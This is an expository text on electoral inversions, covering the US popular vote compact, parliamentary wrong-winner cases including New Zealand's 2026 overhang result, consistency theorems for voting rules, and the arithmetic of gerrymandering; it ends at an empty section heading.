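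Another worry is that the national result could be disputed. Fund (2026), in *Democrats’ Midterm Gains Could Trigger National Popular Vote Compact Before 2028*, reports that critics expect disputes over election integrity and greater polarisation. The 2000 election is good evidence against the concern about election integrity. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by less than 0.01 percentage points, while Gore led nationally by more than half a million votes. An error of a few hundred votes could have changed who became president but not who won the popular vote.

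The critics still have a point about very close national votes, because there is no national recount and each state has its own rules. If the compact had been in force in 1960, officials would have had to decide how to count Alabama's votes before they could say who had won.

The political objection is that the compact needs the support of the states that gain most from the current system. Sisolak said in the veto that the compact "could diminish the role of smaller states like Nevada". Rahmanan (2026), in *America's swing states face a King Lear dilemma*, notes that Nevada owes its influence to its close elections. In 2024, 94% of the candidates' in-person campaign events between the party conventions and election day were in seven states.

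Supporters see the same figure as an argument for the compact, because candidates have little reason to seek votes anywhere else. Under a national count, an extra vote would count as much in Los Angeles as in Philadelphia. Candidates might still campaign unevenly, concentrating on big cities or wherever extra votes were easiest to win.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, supports a national popular vote and believes the state could still play "a massive role" under one, but he has not yet committed Pennsylvania to joining. Wisconsin's incoming governor, David Crowley, has also shown interest. Rahmanan reports that leaders in the other states seem less certain.

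## How often do parliamentary districts put the second-placed party first?

In Britain's general election of February 1974, the Conservatives won 37.9% of the vote and Labour won 37.2%. Labour still took more seats in the House of Commons, 301 to 297, and its leader, Harold Wilson, became prime minister. When several parties compete, a "wrong winner" is a party that wins the most seats with fewer votes than a rival, as Labour did.

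Saying that the party with the most votes lost is a weaker claim than saying that a majority lost. In February 1974 the Conservatives won the most votes, but 62% of voters chose someone else. A British ballot records only a first choice, so nobody knows which of the two main parties most people preferred. About a quarter of voters backed neither, and if 52% of them preferred Labour to the Conservatives, so did most voters overall. May's theorem doesn't show that the Conservatives should have won, because it singles out majority rule only when there are two options.

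Coalitions complicate the claim further, because a government needs majority support in parliament, not necessarily first place. In Canada's 2021 election the Conservatives won 33.7% of the vote to the Liberals' 32.6%, but the Liberals stayed in office and soon signed a support agreement with the New Democratic Party. Together the two parties had won 50.4% of the vote. Whether Canada had an inversion depends on whether one compares single parties or the groups that govern together.

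Whether an election counts as an inversion can depend on who is counted as part of a party. In February 1974, seven Ulster Unionists won seats after their party had broken with the Conservatives, its allies at earlier elections. With those seven, the Conservatives would have had 304 seats to Labour's 301, and there would have been no inversion.

### The main cases

| Election | First in votes | Its seats | Second in votes | Its seats |
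|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1951 | Labour, 48.8% | 295 | Conservatives and allies, 48.0% | 321 |
| UK, February 1974 | Conservatives, 37.9% | 297 | Labour, 37.2% | 301 |
| Canada 1979 | Liberals, 40.1% | 114 | Progressive Conservatives, 35.9% | 136 |
| Canada 2019 | Conservatives, 34.3% | 121 | Liberals, 33.1% | 157 |
| Canada 2021 | Conservatives, 33.7% | 119 | Liberals, 32.6% | 160 |
| New Zealand 1978 | Labour, 40.4% | 40 | National Party, 39.8% | 51 |
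| New Zealand 1981 | Labour, 39.0% | 43 | National Party, 38.8% | 47 |
| Australia 1990 | Liberal–National coalition, 50.1% | 69 | Labor, 49.9% | 78 |
| Australia 1998 | Labor, 51.0% | 67 | Liberal–National coalition, 49.0% | 80 |
| Quebec 1966 | Liberals, 47.3% | 50 | Union Nationale, 40.8% | 56 |
| British Columbia 1996 | Liberals, 41.8% | 33 | New Democrats, 39.5% | 39 |
| Quebec 1998 | Liberals, 43.6% | 48 | Parti Québécois, 42.9% | 76 |

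The Australian cases are the strongest because an actual majority of voters preferred the side that lost. Australians rank the candidates, so officials can assign each ballot to whichever of the two main sides the voter ranked higher. The percentages in the table are these two-party figures. In 1998, 51% of voters preferred Labor to the governing coalition, but the coalition kept power with 80 of the 148 seats.

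Britain's 1951 election comes close to a two-party example of this reversal, since the two main parties shared almost 97% of the vote. Labour led by 230,684 votes, but this somewhat exaggerates its lead because four Ulster Unionists, then allied with the Conservatives, ran unopposed, so their supporters could not vote.

Neither side of politics has benefited consistently. In Canada, the geographic distribution of votes hurt the Liberals in 1979, when they won 67 of Quebec's 75 seats by large margins. It hurt the Conservatives in 2019 and 2021, when they won nearly all the seats in Alberta and Saskatchewan by large margins. The largest gap in the table is from Quebec in 1966, when the Liberals led by 6.5 points but won fewer seats because their votes were concentrated in Montreal and the electoral map gave rural areas extra weight.

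Quebec's election of October 2026 doesn't belong in the table because the Parti Québécois came first in both votes (28.0%) and seats (60 of 127). The Liberals came second in both, with 24.2% and 39 seats. CP24's *Leaders react as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026) gives an election-night seat count of 59 to 40, with the parties in the same order. Among the smaller parties, the Coalition Avenir Québec, which had been in government, won more votes than Québec solidaire (13.4% to 12.4%) but no seats, while Québec solidaire won nine.

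Famous cases don't show how common these results are. From 1945 to 2025, the four countries in the table held 96 national elections in which districts alone decided the seats.

| Country | Elections | Inversions | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 2 | 1951, February 1974 |
| Canada | 26 | 4 | 1957, 1979, 2019, 2021 |
| New Zealand, to 1993 | 17 | 2 | 1978, 1981 |
| Australia | 31 | 5 | 1954, 1961, 1969, 1990, 1998 |
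| Total | 96 | 13 | |

That is about one election in seven, compared with one in 12 or 13 for the US presidency. It is probably too high for district systems in general, because all four countries were included because they have had inversions. The first three Australian cases are also based on estimates, since officials didn't yet work out the two-party preference of every ballot. Going further back would add cases. Lahrach and Merlin (2010), in *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox*, count four British inversions in the twentieth century, the other two being 1910 and 1929.

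### What a third party changes

With three parties, just over a third of the votes can win a district. A party could therefore win a majority of equal-sized districts with just over a sixth of the national vote, compared with just over a quarter against a single opponent. In the extreme case, one of its rivals gets almost two-thirds of the national vote by taking every vote in the districts it wins and almost a third in the others.

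Nothing so extreme happens in practice, but winning a district with less than half the vote is normal. In New Zealand's 2026 election, 40 of the 71 district winners did so (Beban and Scriven, 2026, *A better visual breakdown of the final 2026 election results*).

A third party can also make it unclear whether an inversion has happened. In the 1985 local elections in the French department of Bouches-du-Rhône, the left won 43.5% of the vote and 13 seats, the moderate right 43.3% and nine seats, and the far-right National Front 13.2% and one seat. The left came first in both votes and seats if the two right-wing groups are counted separately, but if they are counted as one camp, that camp lost with 56.5% of the vote. In one district the left won with 35.5%, against 32.6% for the moderate right and 31.9% for the National Front. Whether that result went against most voters there depends on whether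 National Front supporters would have preferred the moderate right to the left.

### French local elections as a test of the models

There are too few national elections to test the probability models, so Lahrach and Merlin studied France's cantonal elections, which chose the departments' councils. Each department was divided into cantons, about 39 on average, and each canton elected one councillor in up to two rounds of voting. Half the seats were up for election every three years. The study covers 93 departments in the seven elections from 1985 to 2004, or 651 departmental elections.

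Because French politics had more than two parties and the elections had two rounds, the study compared votes with seats in four ways. The table shows the number of inversions under each. The percentages also count each tie in seats as half an inversion.

| Votes counted | Clear inversions | Rate in all contests | Rate in contests with a margin under 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only votes for winning candidates | 45 | 8.6% | 23.2% |
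| All votes, with the far right counted as part of the right | 68 | 12.1% | 28.8% |
| All votes, with the far right counted separately | 64 | 11.5% | 28.4% |
| Second-round votes and seats only | 63 | 13.5% | 24.2% |

The first method counts only the votes for winning candidates, so it is not a true pooled count. In Aveyron in 2004, it puts the left ahead by 60% to 40%, but the left trailed by 48% to 52% when all votes were included. The other methods give similar totals but also disagree about which contests were inversions. Lahrach and Merlin list only seven cases that appear under all four methods.

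The coin-toss model predicts a rate of about 25% and the uniform model about 28%. These predictions are higher than those for many equal units because they allow for cantons of very different sizes. The observed rate in all contests is only about half as high, as expected, because the models describe evenly matched sides and many departments lean heavily one way. In 21 departments there was no inversion by any method, and all but one of these favoured the same camp every time.

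In the close contests, the observed rates of 23% to 29% match the models well, but the match depends on the cutoff for a close contest. Among departments that sometimes changed sides, the rate was 30% to 40% when Lahrach and Merlin included only margins of up to 5 points, and 15% to 22% when they included margins of up to 20. They acknowledge that their 10-point limit is arbitrary. Their data therefore support the models' approximate rates for close elections and the fall in risk as the lead grows, but they can't show which model is right.

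They also noticed that inversions usually helped the camp that was doing badly nationally. They attribute this to well-known incumbents who held on to their cantons while their party lost votes elsewhere. A camp that won the most seats in this way didn't necessarily control the council, because the other half of the councillors kept their seats until the next election.

### New Zealand abandons winner-take-all

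New Zealand had two inversions in a row. In 1978 the governing National Party trailed Labour by about 10,000 votes and won 51 of the 92 seats. In 1981 it trailed by about 4,000 and won 47. Voters for the third party, Social Credit, had more reason to complain than Labour's did. Their party won one seat with 16% of the vote in 1978 and two seats with 21% in 1981.

Labour won the next election, in 1984, and set up a Royal Commission on the Electoral System. In 1986 the commission recommended mixed-member proportional voting (MMP), modelled on the German system. Neither main party was keen to adopt it, but National promised a referendum in its 1990 campaign and held one in 1992, after winning. About 85% of voters supported a change, and 71% chose MMP from the four alternatives. In a binding referendum the next year, MMP beat the existing system by 54% to 46%. New Zealand first used MMP in 1996,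 and 58% of voters chose to keep it in 2011.

Under MMP each voter has two votes. One is for a candidate in their district, and the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. The other is for a party, and the nationwide party vote determines how many seats each party should have in total. If a party wins fewer districts than that, candidates from its national list fill the remaining seats. A party qualifies for a share of the seats by winning at least 5% of the party vote or at least one district.

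Normally, then, winning more districts doesn't give a party more seats in total, but means that fewer of its seats go to list candidates. The Electoral Commission's *2020 General Election official results* show 72 district seats and 48 list seats, which add up to the intended 120.

The exception is a party that wins more districts than the number of seats its party vote entitles it to. It keeps the extra seats, which are called *overhang seats*. There were few of these until 2026. The Electoral Commission's *Official results for the 2023 General Election* show a parliament of 122 seats, two more than usual, because Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, won six districts when its party vote entitled it to four seats.

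### The inversion of November 2026

On 7 November 2026, for the first time under MMP, the party with the most party votes did not win the most seats. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) reports that, in the Electoral Commission's final results, Labour won 29.88% of the party vote and National 28.35%. National won 40 seats and Labour 36.

The seats were worked out as follows.

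1. The commission set aside parties that had neither 5% of the party vote nor a district. They had 0.9% of the vote between them.
2. It divided 120 seats among the rest with the Sainte-Laguë formula. This divides each party's votes by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and gives the seats to the 120 largest results. Labour was entitled to 36 seats and National to 34.
3. Labour had won far fewer than 36 districts, so candidates from its list made up the difference.
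4. National had won 40 districts, six more than its entitlement. It kept all 40 and got no list seats.
5. Te Pāti Māori had won five districts and was entitled to one seat, so it kept four extra.
6. No other party lost seats to make room for these ten, so parliament grew to 130.

The party votes in this table come from Farrar (2026), in *2026 Final Results by type*.

| Party | Party vote | Seats earned by party vote | Overhang | Total seats |
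|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 29.9% | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| National | 28.4% | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Greens | 14.1% | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| ACT | 10.5% | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| New Zealand First | 9.6% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Opportunity | 6.1% | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Te Pāti Māori | 0.6% | 1 | 4 | 5 |

National did well in the districts partly because many people split their two votes. In the vote for district candidates, National led Labour by 40.0% to 34.0%. By that measure National deserved to come first, and the result was an inversion only when measured by the party vote. In 1978 and 1981 people had just one vote, so there was only one measure. The party vote is still the better standard for 2026, because under MMP it is meant to set each party's share of parliament.

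National's district votes were also distributed in a way that helped it win seats. Beban and Scriven found that the party won 11 of the 15 districts in medium-sized cities and 17 of the 18 rural ones.

Te Pāti Māori's supporters seem to have split their votes even more. Its share of the party vote fell by 2.4 points from 2023, while the Greens gained 2.5. Farrar suggests that the whole Green increase may have come from tactical voting.

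### Who can form a government?

The largest party doesn't automatically govern under MMP. In 2017 National won the most votes and the most seats, but Labour, New Zealand First and the Greens, which together won 50.4% of the vote, formed a government. In the 2026 election, the balance between groups of parties matters more than the order of the top two.

National's outgoing coalition with ACT and New Zealand First won 48.5% of the party vote, and the opposition of Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 44.6%. The coalition also won more seats, 65 to 58, so there was no inversion between these two blocs. Neither had a majority, and the other seven seats went to Opportunity, a new party in parliament that belonged to neither bloc.

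The overhang did change which governments were possible.

| | Party vote | Seats without overhang | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, ACT and New Zealand First | 48.5% | 59 | 65 |
| Labour, Greens and Te Pāti Māori | 44.6% | 54 | 58 |
| Opportunity | 6.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Needed for a majority | | 61 | 66 |

Without overhang seats, the opposition and Opportunity could have formed a government with 61 of 120 seats and 50.7% of the party vote. In the actual parliament they had 65 of 130, one short of a majority. Only the outgoing coalition could reach a majority by adding Opportunity.

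Te Pāti Māori's extra seats also mattered. If only National had had an overhang, parliament would have had 126 members, and the coalition's 65 seats would have been a majority won with less than half the vote.

One district could have had the same effect. In the Hamilton East recount, Labour's Georgie Dansey beat National's Ryan Hamilton by 16,223 votes to 16,034 (The Straits Times, *New Zealand's Labour wins second recount in setback for National*, 2026). In an election where 2.9 million people voted, Hamilton would have won the district if 95 of Dansey's voters had switched to him. Labour would have kept the same number of seats, because another list candidate would have taken Dansey's place. But National would have had 41 seats and the coalition 66 of 131, enough to govern alone.

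The overhang also meant that a small change in National's party vote would have had almost no effect on its seats. The Spinoff's *Live updates as the final NZ election results are revealed* (2026) pointed out before the final count that National could lose seats only by losing districts, since a lower party vote would enlarge its overhang. National's supporters could have helped the coalition more by giving their party votes to ACT. If a tenth of them had done so, ACT would have gained about three seats and National would have kept all 40. The coalition would then have had a majority, 68 of 133 seats, with the same total vote.

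New Zealand could prevent this by changing how it treats overhang seats. Germany used to give the other parties extra seats until seat shares roughly matched the party vote, and it now leaves some district winners without a seat. If New Zealand corrected only National's overhang, extra seats would work. In a parliament of about 140, National's 40 seats would be proportional and Labour would have about 42. But Te Pāti Māori won five seats with 0.6% of the party vote, so making those proportional too would take a parliament of more than 700. Leaving some district winners without a seat would keep parliament at 120 and put Labour ahead by 36 to 34, but six National and four Te Pāti Māori candidates would win their districts and not enter parliament.

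## Which aggregation rules survive splitting and merging the electorate?

New Zealand could have prevented its 2026 inversion by keeping each party's seats in line with its party vote. That remedy doesn't work when there is only one office to fill or one decision to make. Preventing an inversion in those cases would require a different voting rule that gives the same winner whether officials count votes by unit or all together.

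Two requirements with similar names are easy to confuse here.

- **Consistency**, also called reinforcement, applies only to electorates that agree. If two separate electorates choose the same option, they must still choose it when they merge.
- **Representative consistency** applies to every possible set of votes. The unit-first count must always have the same winner as the pooled count.

Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, meets the first requirement and fails the second. In Miller's nine-voter example, R wins each of the first two districts by 2–1. If those two districts merge, R still wins by 4–2, as consistency requires. Adding the third district, which D won 3–0, puts D ahead by 5–4. This doesn't violate consistency, because the third district chose a different winner.

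If a rule is consistent, an option that wins every unit also wins the pooled count, so an inversion can occur only when the units don't all have the same winner. With an inconsistent rule, an option can lose the pooled count even after winning every unit.

### Rules that add up points

A *scoring rule* gives each option a fixed number of points for its place in each voter's ranking, and the option with the most points wins. With three options, plurality voting gives 1 point for first place and none for second or third. The *Borda count* gives 2 points for first, 1 for second and none for third.

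Scoring rules are consistent because points add up across groups. If A leads B by 50 points to 40 in one town and by 30 to 25 in another, A leads by 80 to 65 overall. An option with at least as many points as every rival in both towns also has at least as many in total. If A and B tie for first place in one town and A alone wins the other, A alone wins the merged vote.

The economists John Smith (1973) and Peyton Young (1975) proved that almost no rules except scoring rules are consistent. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) give Young's version in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*: a rule that works for any number of voters is a scoring rule if and only if it satisfies consistency, continuity, and two of May's conditions, anonymity and neutrality. Continuity means that when one group vastly outnumbers another, the larger group decides the result and the smaller one can at most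 break ties.

According to *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, Smith's version covers rules that rank the options, while Young's covers rules that choose one or more winners. Without continuity, a second scoring rule may break ties left by the first. For example, the Borda count could decide between options that tie under plurality voting.

The reason is geometric. Each possible election can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Merging two electorates gives a point on the straight line between them. If A wins at both ends of the line, consistency requires A to win everywhere along it, so the region where A wins has no dents, and neither does any other option's region. Regions without dents can fill the space only if they meet along flat boundaries. A flat boundary between A and B corresponds to comparing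 two weighted sums of ballots, and the weights are the points in a scoring rule.

The four conditions don't guarantee a sensible rule, since a rule that gives a point only for last place also satisfies them. But the only choice they leave is how many points each place should earn. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses Young's theorem to make a different argument for scoring rules. It shows that, under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, some scoring rule gives voters the highest expected welfare.

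### Rules based on head-to-head majorities

Many voting theorists think a rule should elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that every such rule fails consistency. Brandt and colleagues give a short proof using two electorates, one with six voters and one with three.

| Ranking | First electorate | Second electorate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
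| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 9 |

1. In the first electorate, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4–2. There is no Condorcet winner, but the rule must still choose at least one option. Suppose A is among its choices. If it chose only B or C, the same proof would work with the options renamed.
2. In the second electorate, A beats C by 2–1 and B by 3–0. A is the Condorcet winner and must win.
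3. Both electorates have now chosen A, so consistency requires A to win when they merge.
4. In the merged electorate, C beats A by 5–4 and B by 5–4. C is the Condorcet winner, so the rule must choose C instead.

The first electorate prefers C to A by two votes, but C loses to B and so is not the Condorcet winner. All three voters in the second electorate rank B last, which reverses C's loss to B when the electorates merge. The second electorate prefers A to C by only one vote, so C stays ahead of A.

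Scoring rules keep A as the winner. Under plurality voting, A, B and C tie with two votes each in the first electorate, and A wins the merged vote with four votes to C's three and B's two. The Borda count gives each option 6 points in the first electorate, and the merged totals are 11 for A, 10 for C and 6 for B. These results are consistent, but five of the nine voters prefer C to A.

No scoring rule can avoid this kind of result in every election. Brandt and colleagues give an example with only five voters. Two rank the options A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats both B and C by 3–2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so they get the same number of points under every scoring rule, and A can't be the only winner.

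Very small electorates are an exception. Young and Levenglick's argument needed 13 voters, and Brandt and colleagues reduced that to eight with a computer search. For three options and at most seven voters, they found a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and never fails consistency, though it favours some options over others when breaking ties. If the rule must treat all voters and all options alike, the conflict appears with five voters.

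### Instant-runoff voting

In *instant-runoff voting*, often called ranked-choice voting in the United States, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out and those ballots move to their next choice. This continues until one candidate has a majority. McCune and Wilson (2025) show in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* how a candidate can win in each of two groups but lose when the groups merge.

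| Ballots | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| A, then C | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 89 | 13 | 102 |
| C, then A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C, then B | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 272 | 25 | 297 |

- In the first group, A has 88 first choices, B has 89 and C has 95. A drops out, and B beats C by 137–135.
- In the second group, B has 13 of the 25 first choices and wins immediately.
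- When everyone votes together, A has 100 first choices, B has 102 and C has 95. C drops out, and A beats B by 150–147.

B wins both groups but loses the election because B faces C in the first group's runoff but A in the full election's. If the same two candidates had met in a runoff in both groups, their votes would have added up and the winner of both runoffs would have won overall. The failure also can't occur if the overall winner has more than half the first choices, because that candidate must have a majority in at least one of the groups.

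McCune and Wilson checked the ballots from 416 elections, mostly American and Scottish political contests, to see whether any division of an election's ballots into two groups would let a losing candidate win both. They found such a division in 19 of the 132 elections with exactly three candidates (14%). After they reduced the larger contests to the last three candidates, the total was 103 of the 416 elections (25%). The rate was 38% among elections in which none of the three had a majority of first choices.

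Under instant runoff, even a clear winner can lose in both groups when the electorate is split in two. In a 2023 Minneapolis city council election, one candidate had the most first choices, beat both rivals head to head and won the instant runoff. Yet the ballots could be divided into two groups so that the runner-up won both.

These rates measure how often a suitable division exists, even if nobody would ever use it. Voters in the same group may have nothing in common except their part in producing the paradox. When McCune and Wilson allowed only divisions that kept each voting precinct whole, they found just nine cases in 304 elections, or 3%. Even that figure comes from searching many combinations of precincts, some of them scattered across the map.

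A few of the divisions do look natural. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick won both the district's two northernmost precincts and the rest of the district when each was counted separately, but lost the election. In Alaska's special election for the US House the same year, Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head but had the fewest first choices. The state's legislative districts can be divided in hundreds of ways into two groups that Begich would have won separately.

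Earlier researchers had reported that the paradox was extremely rare. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman simulated pairs of separate elections, merged each pair and found a failure about 0.02% of the time. Their method is closer to a country whose units already exist, since nobody chooses the division after seeing the ballots. But they drew both electorates from the same distribution, so their figure may be too low for regions with very different politics. The two sets of results are compatible because many close elections can be divided in a way that produces the paradox, but a division fixed in advance will rarely do so.

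### Choosing a ranking or a lottery

Consistency and Condorcet's principle conflict partly because a rule is required to choose a winner. *Kemeny's rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, chooses a complete ranking instead. It compares every possible ranking with every ballot and counts one disagreement for each pair of options they put in opposite orders. The ranking with the fewest disagreements wins, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it comes first in that ranking.

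Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. Disagreements add up across groups as points do, so a ranking that has the fewest in each of two electorates also has the fewest when they merge. Kemeny's rule is therefore consistent for whole rankings. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only neutral rule that has this property and also satisfies a version of Condorcet's principle for rankings.

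The nine-voter example in which every Condorcet rule failed also shows how Kemeny's rule avoids that failure. The table lists the disagreements for four of the six possible rankings. The other two have more disagreements than the winning ranking in every column.

| Possible result | First electorate | Second electorate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 8 | 16 |
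| C, A, B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Three rankings tie in the first electorate, but none of them is A, C, B, the winning ranking in the second. Consistency for rankings applies only when the two electorates share a winning ranking, so it doesn't restrict the merged result, which is C, A, B.

This escape is unsatisfying if only first place matters, because A tops a winning ranking in both electorates, yet C comes top when they merge. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) separates "reinforcement", which concerns whole rankings, from "reinforcement at the top", which concerns only the first-placed option. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) makes a related distinction between reinforcement, which Kemeny's rule satisfies, and a much stronger form of consistency, which it doesn't.

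A rule can also produce a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning. A *maximal lottery* is one that no single option beats on average. More exactly, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of option *x*, and *m*(*x*, *y*) the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. The lottery is maximal if, for every option *y*, the sum of *p*(*x*) × *m*(*x*, *y*) over all options *x* is at least zero.

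In the first electorate above, each option beats one rival by two votes and loses to the other by two. A lottery that gives each option a probability of one-third is maximal because these wins and losses cancel out. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1.

Maximal lotteries are consistent because majority margins add up too. If a lottery's expected margin against every option is at least zero in each of two electorates, it is still at least zero when they merge. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) uses a slightly weaker form of consistency, in which the merged electorate must choose any lottery that both electorates chose, but may choose others as well.

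They also consider *composition-consistency*, which concerns options with several near-identical versions. Suppose A and B each have a probability of one-half before a variant of B enters. Every voter ranks the two versions of B next to each other, and in a contest between those versions alone, the original would get two-thirds of the probability. Composition-consistency then requires A to keep its half, the original B to get one-third, and the variant to get one-sixth.

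Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that only maximal lotteries meet both requirements. No rule can meet both without using lotteries. The original proof dealt with fractions of an electorate, and Brandl and Brandt have since extended it to elections with a finite number of voters.

Neither Kemeny's rule nor maximal lotteries can prevent inversions, because both reduce to simple majority rule when there are only two options. For Miller's nine voters, both therefore give one winner when votes are counted by group and another when everyone is counted together.

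A cruder lottery does make the two counts agree. In *random dictatorship*, officials draw one ballot at random and its first choice wins. In Miller's example, D has a 5/9 chance of winning a draw from all nine ballots. Suppose each district instead draws one ballot, and officials then pick one of the three districts at random to decide the winner. D's chance is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3, which is also 5/9. If the districts differed in size, each one's chance of being picked would have to be proportional to its number of voters. A serious drawback of this rule is that the option with fewer votes has a 4/9 chance of winning in this example.

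### Why majority rule fails the stronger test

Among rules without lotteries, representative consistency conflicts with majority rule even when there are only two options. Suppose that the count inside each district, the count of districts and the pooled count all meet May's four conditions. By May's theorem, all three must then use simple majority rule, and Miller's nine-voter example shows that the district-based result can differ from the pooled one.

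Giving larger districts more weight can't help here, because the districts are the same size. No rule that uses only the district winners can always match the pooled count. If one of D's voters in the third district switches to R, D still wins that district, 2–1. The district winners are still R, R and D, but the pooled winner changes from D to R, who now leads 5–4.

Some rules other than majority voting always give the same winner in the unit-first and pooled counts. Suppose that R wins only if everybody votes for R. One vote for D is then enough to win a district, and one district is enough to win the country, so D wins the unit-first count whenever at least one person votes for D. D wins the pooled count under the same condition. However, a single D voter can overrule everyone else.

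Christopher Chambers proved in *Consistent representative democracy* (2007) that this weakness is unavoidable, even with more than two options. The only rules that meet representative consistency and two mild conditions, anonymity and unanimity, are what Chambers calls "partial priority rules", under which each voter can veto certain options. Unanimity means that an option wins if everybody votes for it.

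The simplest example is the *priority rule* that Bervoets and Merlin describe in *On Avoiding Vote Swapping*. The options are listed in a fixed order, and the highest option on the list with at least one vote wins. If the order is A, B, C, a single vote for A defeats millions of votes for B. With only two options, this is the rule that lets one vote for D decide the election. Miller therefore reads the theorem as showing that every two-tier rule that is neutral between candidates allows inversions.

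The theorem also limits what better apportionment can achieve. Bervoets and Merlin (2010) explain in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies* that Chambers uses the same rule in every unit and gives each unit's winner a weight equal to the number of voters there. Even with weights that match the votes exactly, only the veto rules survive splitting and merging.

Chambers assumes that the rule must work for any number of voters and units, and acknowledges that the result might not hold if those numbers were fixed. Some less familiar rule might therefore work in a particular country. Majority rule still fails, because Miller's example has a fixed number of voters and units.

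### What each unit must report

The two counts can always agree if the units report their vote totals instead of only their winners, because adding the totals gives the pooled result.

Percentages also work if each unit reports how many people voted. If D gets 40% in a unit of 100 voters and 60% in a unit of 900, the overall share is 58%, but the simple average is only 50%.

Medians have the same weakness as winners. Suppose nine people in three districts rate a proposal from 1 to 9.

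| | Ratings | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 3.67 |
| District 2 | 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 3.67 |
| District 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Combining the three reports | | 1 | 5.44 |
| Pooling all nine ratings | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 5.44 |

If Miller's nine voters give a rating of 1 instead of voting R and 9 instead of voting D, the median of the district medians is 1, but the median of all nine ratings is 9. When an odd number of people choose between two ratings, the median is the majority's choice.

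Finding the pooled median would require each district to report how many people gave each rating. The averages agree without this detail, but an average changes whenever anyone's rating does, while the median depends only on the middle rating.

For ranked ballots, the amount of information that units must send depends on the rule.

| Rule | What each unit reports | Figures for 3 options | Figures for 10 options |
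|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices for each option | 3 | 10 |
| Borda count | Points for each option | 3 | 10 |
| Kemeny's rule or maximal lotteries | Majority margin for each pair | 3 | 45 |
| Instant runoff | Number of ballots with each complete ranking | 6 | 3,628,800 |

A rule that fails consistency can still be easy to count locally. Many Condorcet rules need only the majority margins. One is *maximin*, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Officials can find the maximin winner by adding up the margins from every unit, but not from a list of local winners.

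Instant-runoff voting requires more information from each precinct because the later choices that count depend on which candidates are eliminated. McCune and Wilson point out that officials must combine complete ranking information from the precincts, not just their winners or first-choice totals. With three candidates, the first choices and the possible transfers between candidates are enough. With ten, it is easier to send the ballots themselves than a table of every possible ranking.

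Small losses of information do little harm in a contest between two options. If each unit reports the number of voters and D's share to the nearest whole percentage point, the combined share can be wrong by at most half a point, so it can give the wrong winner only if D's true share is within half a point of 50%. Winner-take-all rounds far more coarsely, turning 51% into 100% and 49% into zero.

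## How far can redrawing the groups change the result?

If only each group's winner counts, the result can depend on which voters are grouped together. In Miller's example of nine voters, five for D and four for R, either candidate can win.

| Grouping | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Districts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | R, R, D | R, R, D | D, D, D | R 2, D 1 |
| Second | D, D, R | D, D, R | D, R, R | D 2, R 1 |

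Nobody has changed a vote, and every district still has three voters. There are 280 ways to divide nine people into three groups of three, and R wins in 60 of them (21%). A random grouping would probably elect D, but a supporter of R who controls the grouping can choose one of those 60.

Drawing electoral boundaries for advantage is called *gerrymandering*, after Elbridge Gerry, the governor of Massachusetts in 1812, and a district there that looked like a salamander.

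### How many units can a minority win?

Suppose there are *K* units with *n* voters each, and one side has a share *s* of all the votes, or *sKn* votes. It needs more than *n*/2 votes in every unit it wins. If it wins *w* units, then

*wn*/2 < *sKn*,  so  *w*/*K* < 2*s*.

A side's share of the units must therefore be less than twice its share of the votes. A side with 40% of the votes must win less than 80% of the units. For example, if there are 100 units of 1,001 voters each, that side has 40,040 votes and needs 501 to win a unit. It can win 79 units with 39,579 votes, but winning 80 would take 40,080. With 25% of the votes, the limit is half the units, which is Miller's 25%–75% rule again.

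If the opponents draw the lines instead, they can give every unit a 60–40 split and win all 100. So the smaller side can win anything from 0 to 79 units with the same votes.

To get close to the limit, a party creates distribution effects on purpose. It *packs* some opposing voters into a few units, which the opponents win by landslides, and *cracks* the rest by spreading them over many units, where they narrowly lose. In the example, the opponents get 500 votes in each of the 79 units they lose and almost 98% of the vote in the other 21.

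Such narrow wins are risky. Suppose a party with half of a state's votes draws ten districts so that it has 56% in eight of them and 26% in the other two. It wins eight districts. If its support later falls by seven points everywhere, it gets 43% of the vote and loses all ten. A safer map, with 65% in five districts and 35% in the other five, would still have given it five districts after the same drop. Americans call a gerrymander that backfires like this a *dummymander*.

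### How geography limits the mapmaker

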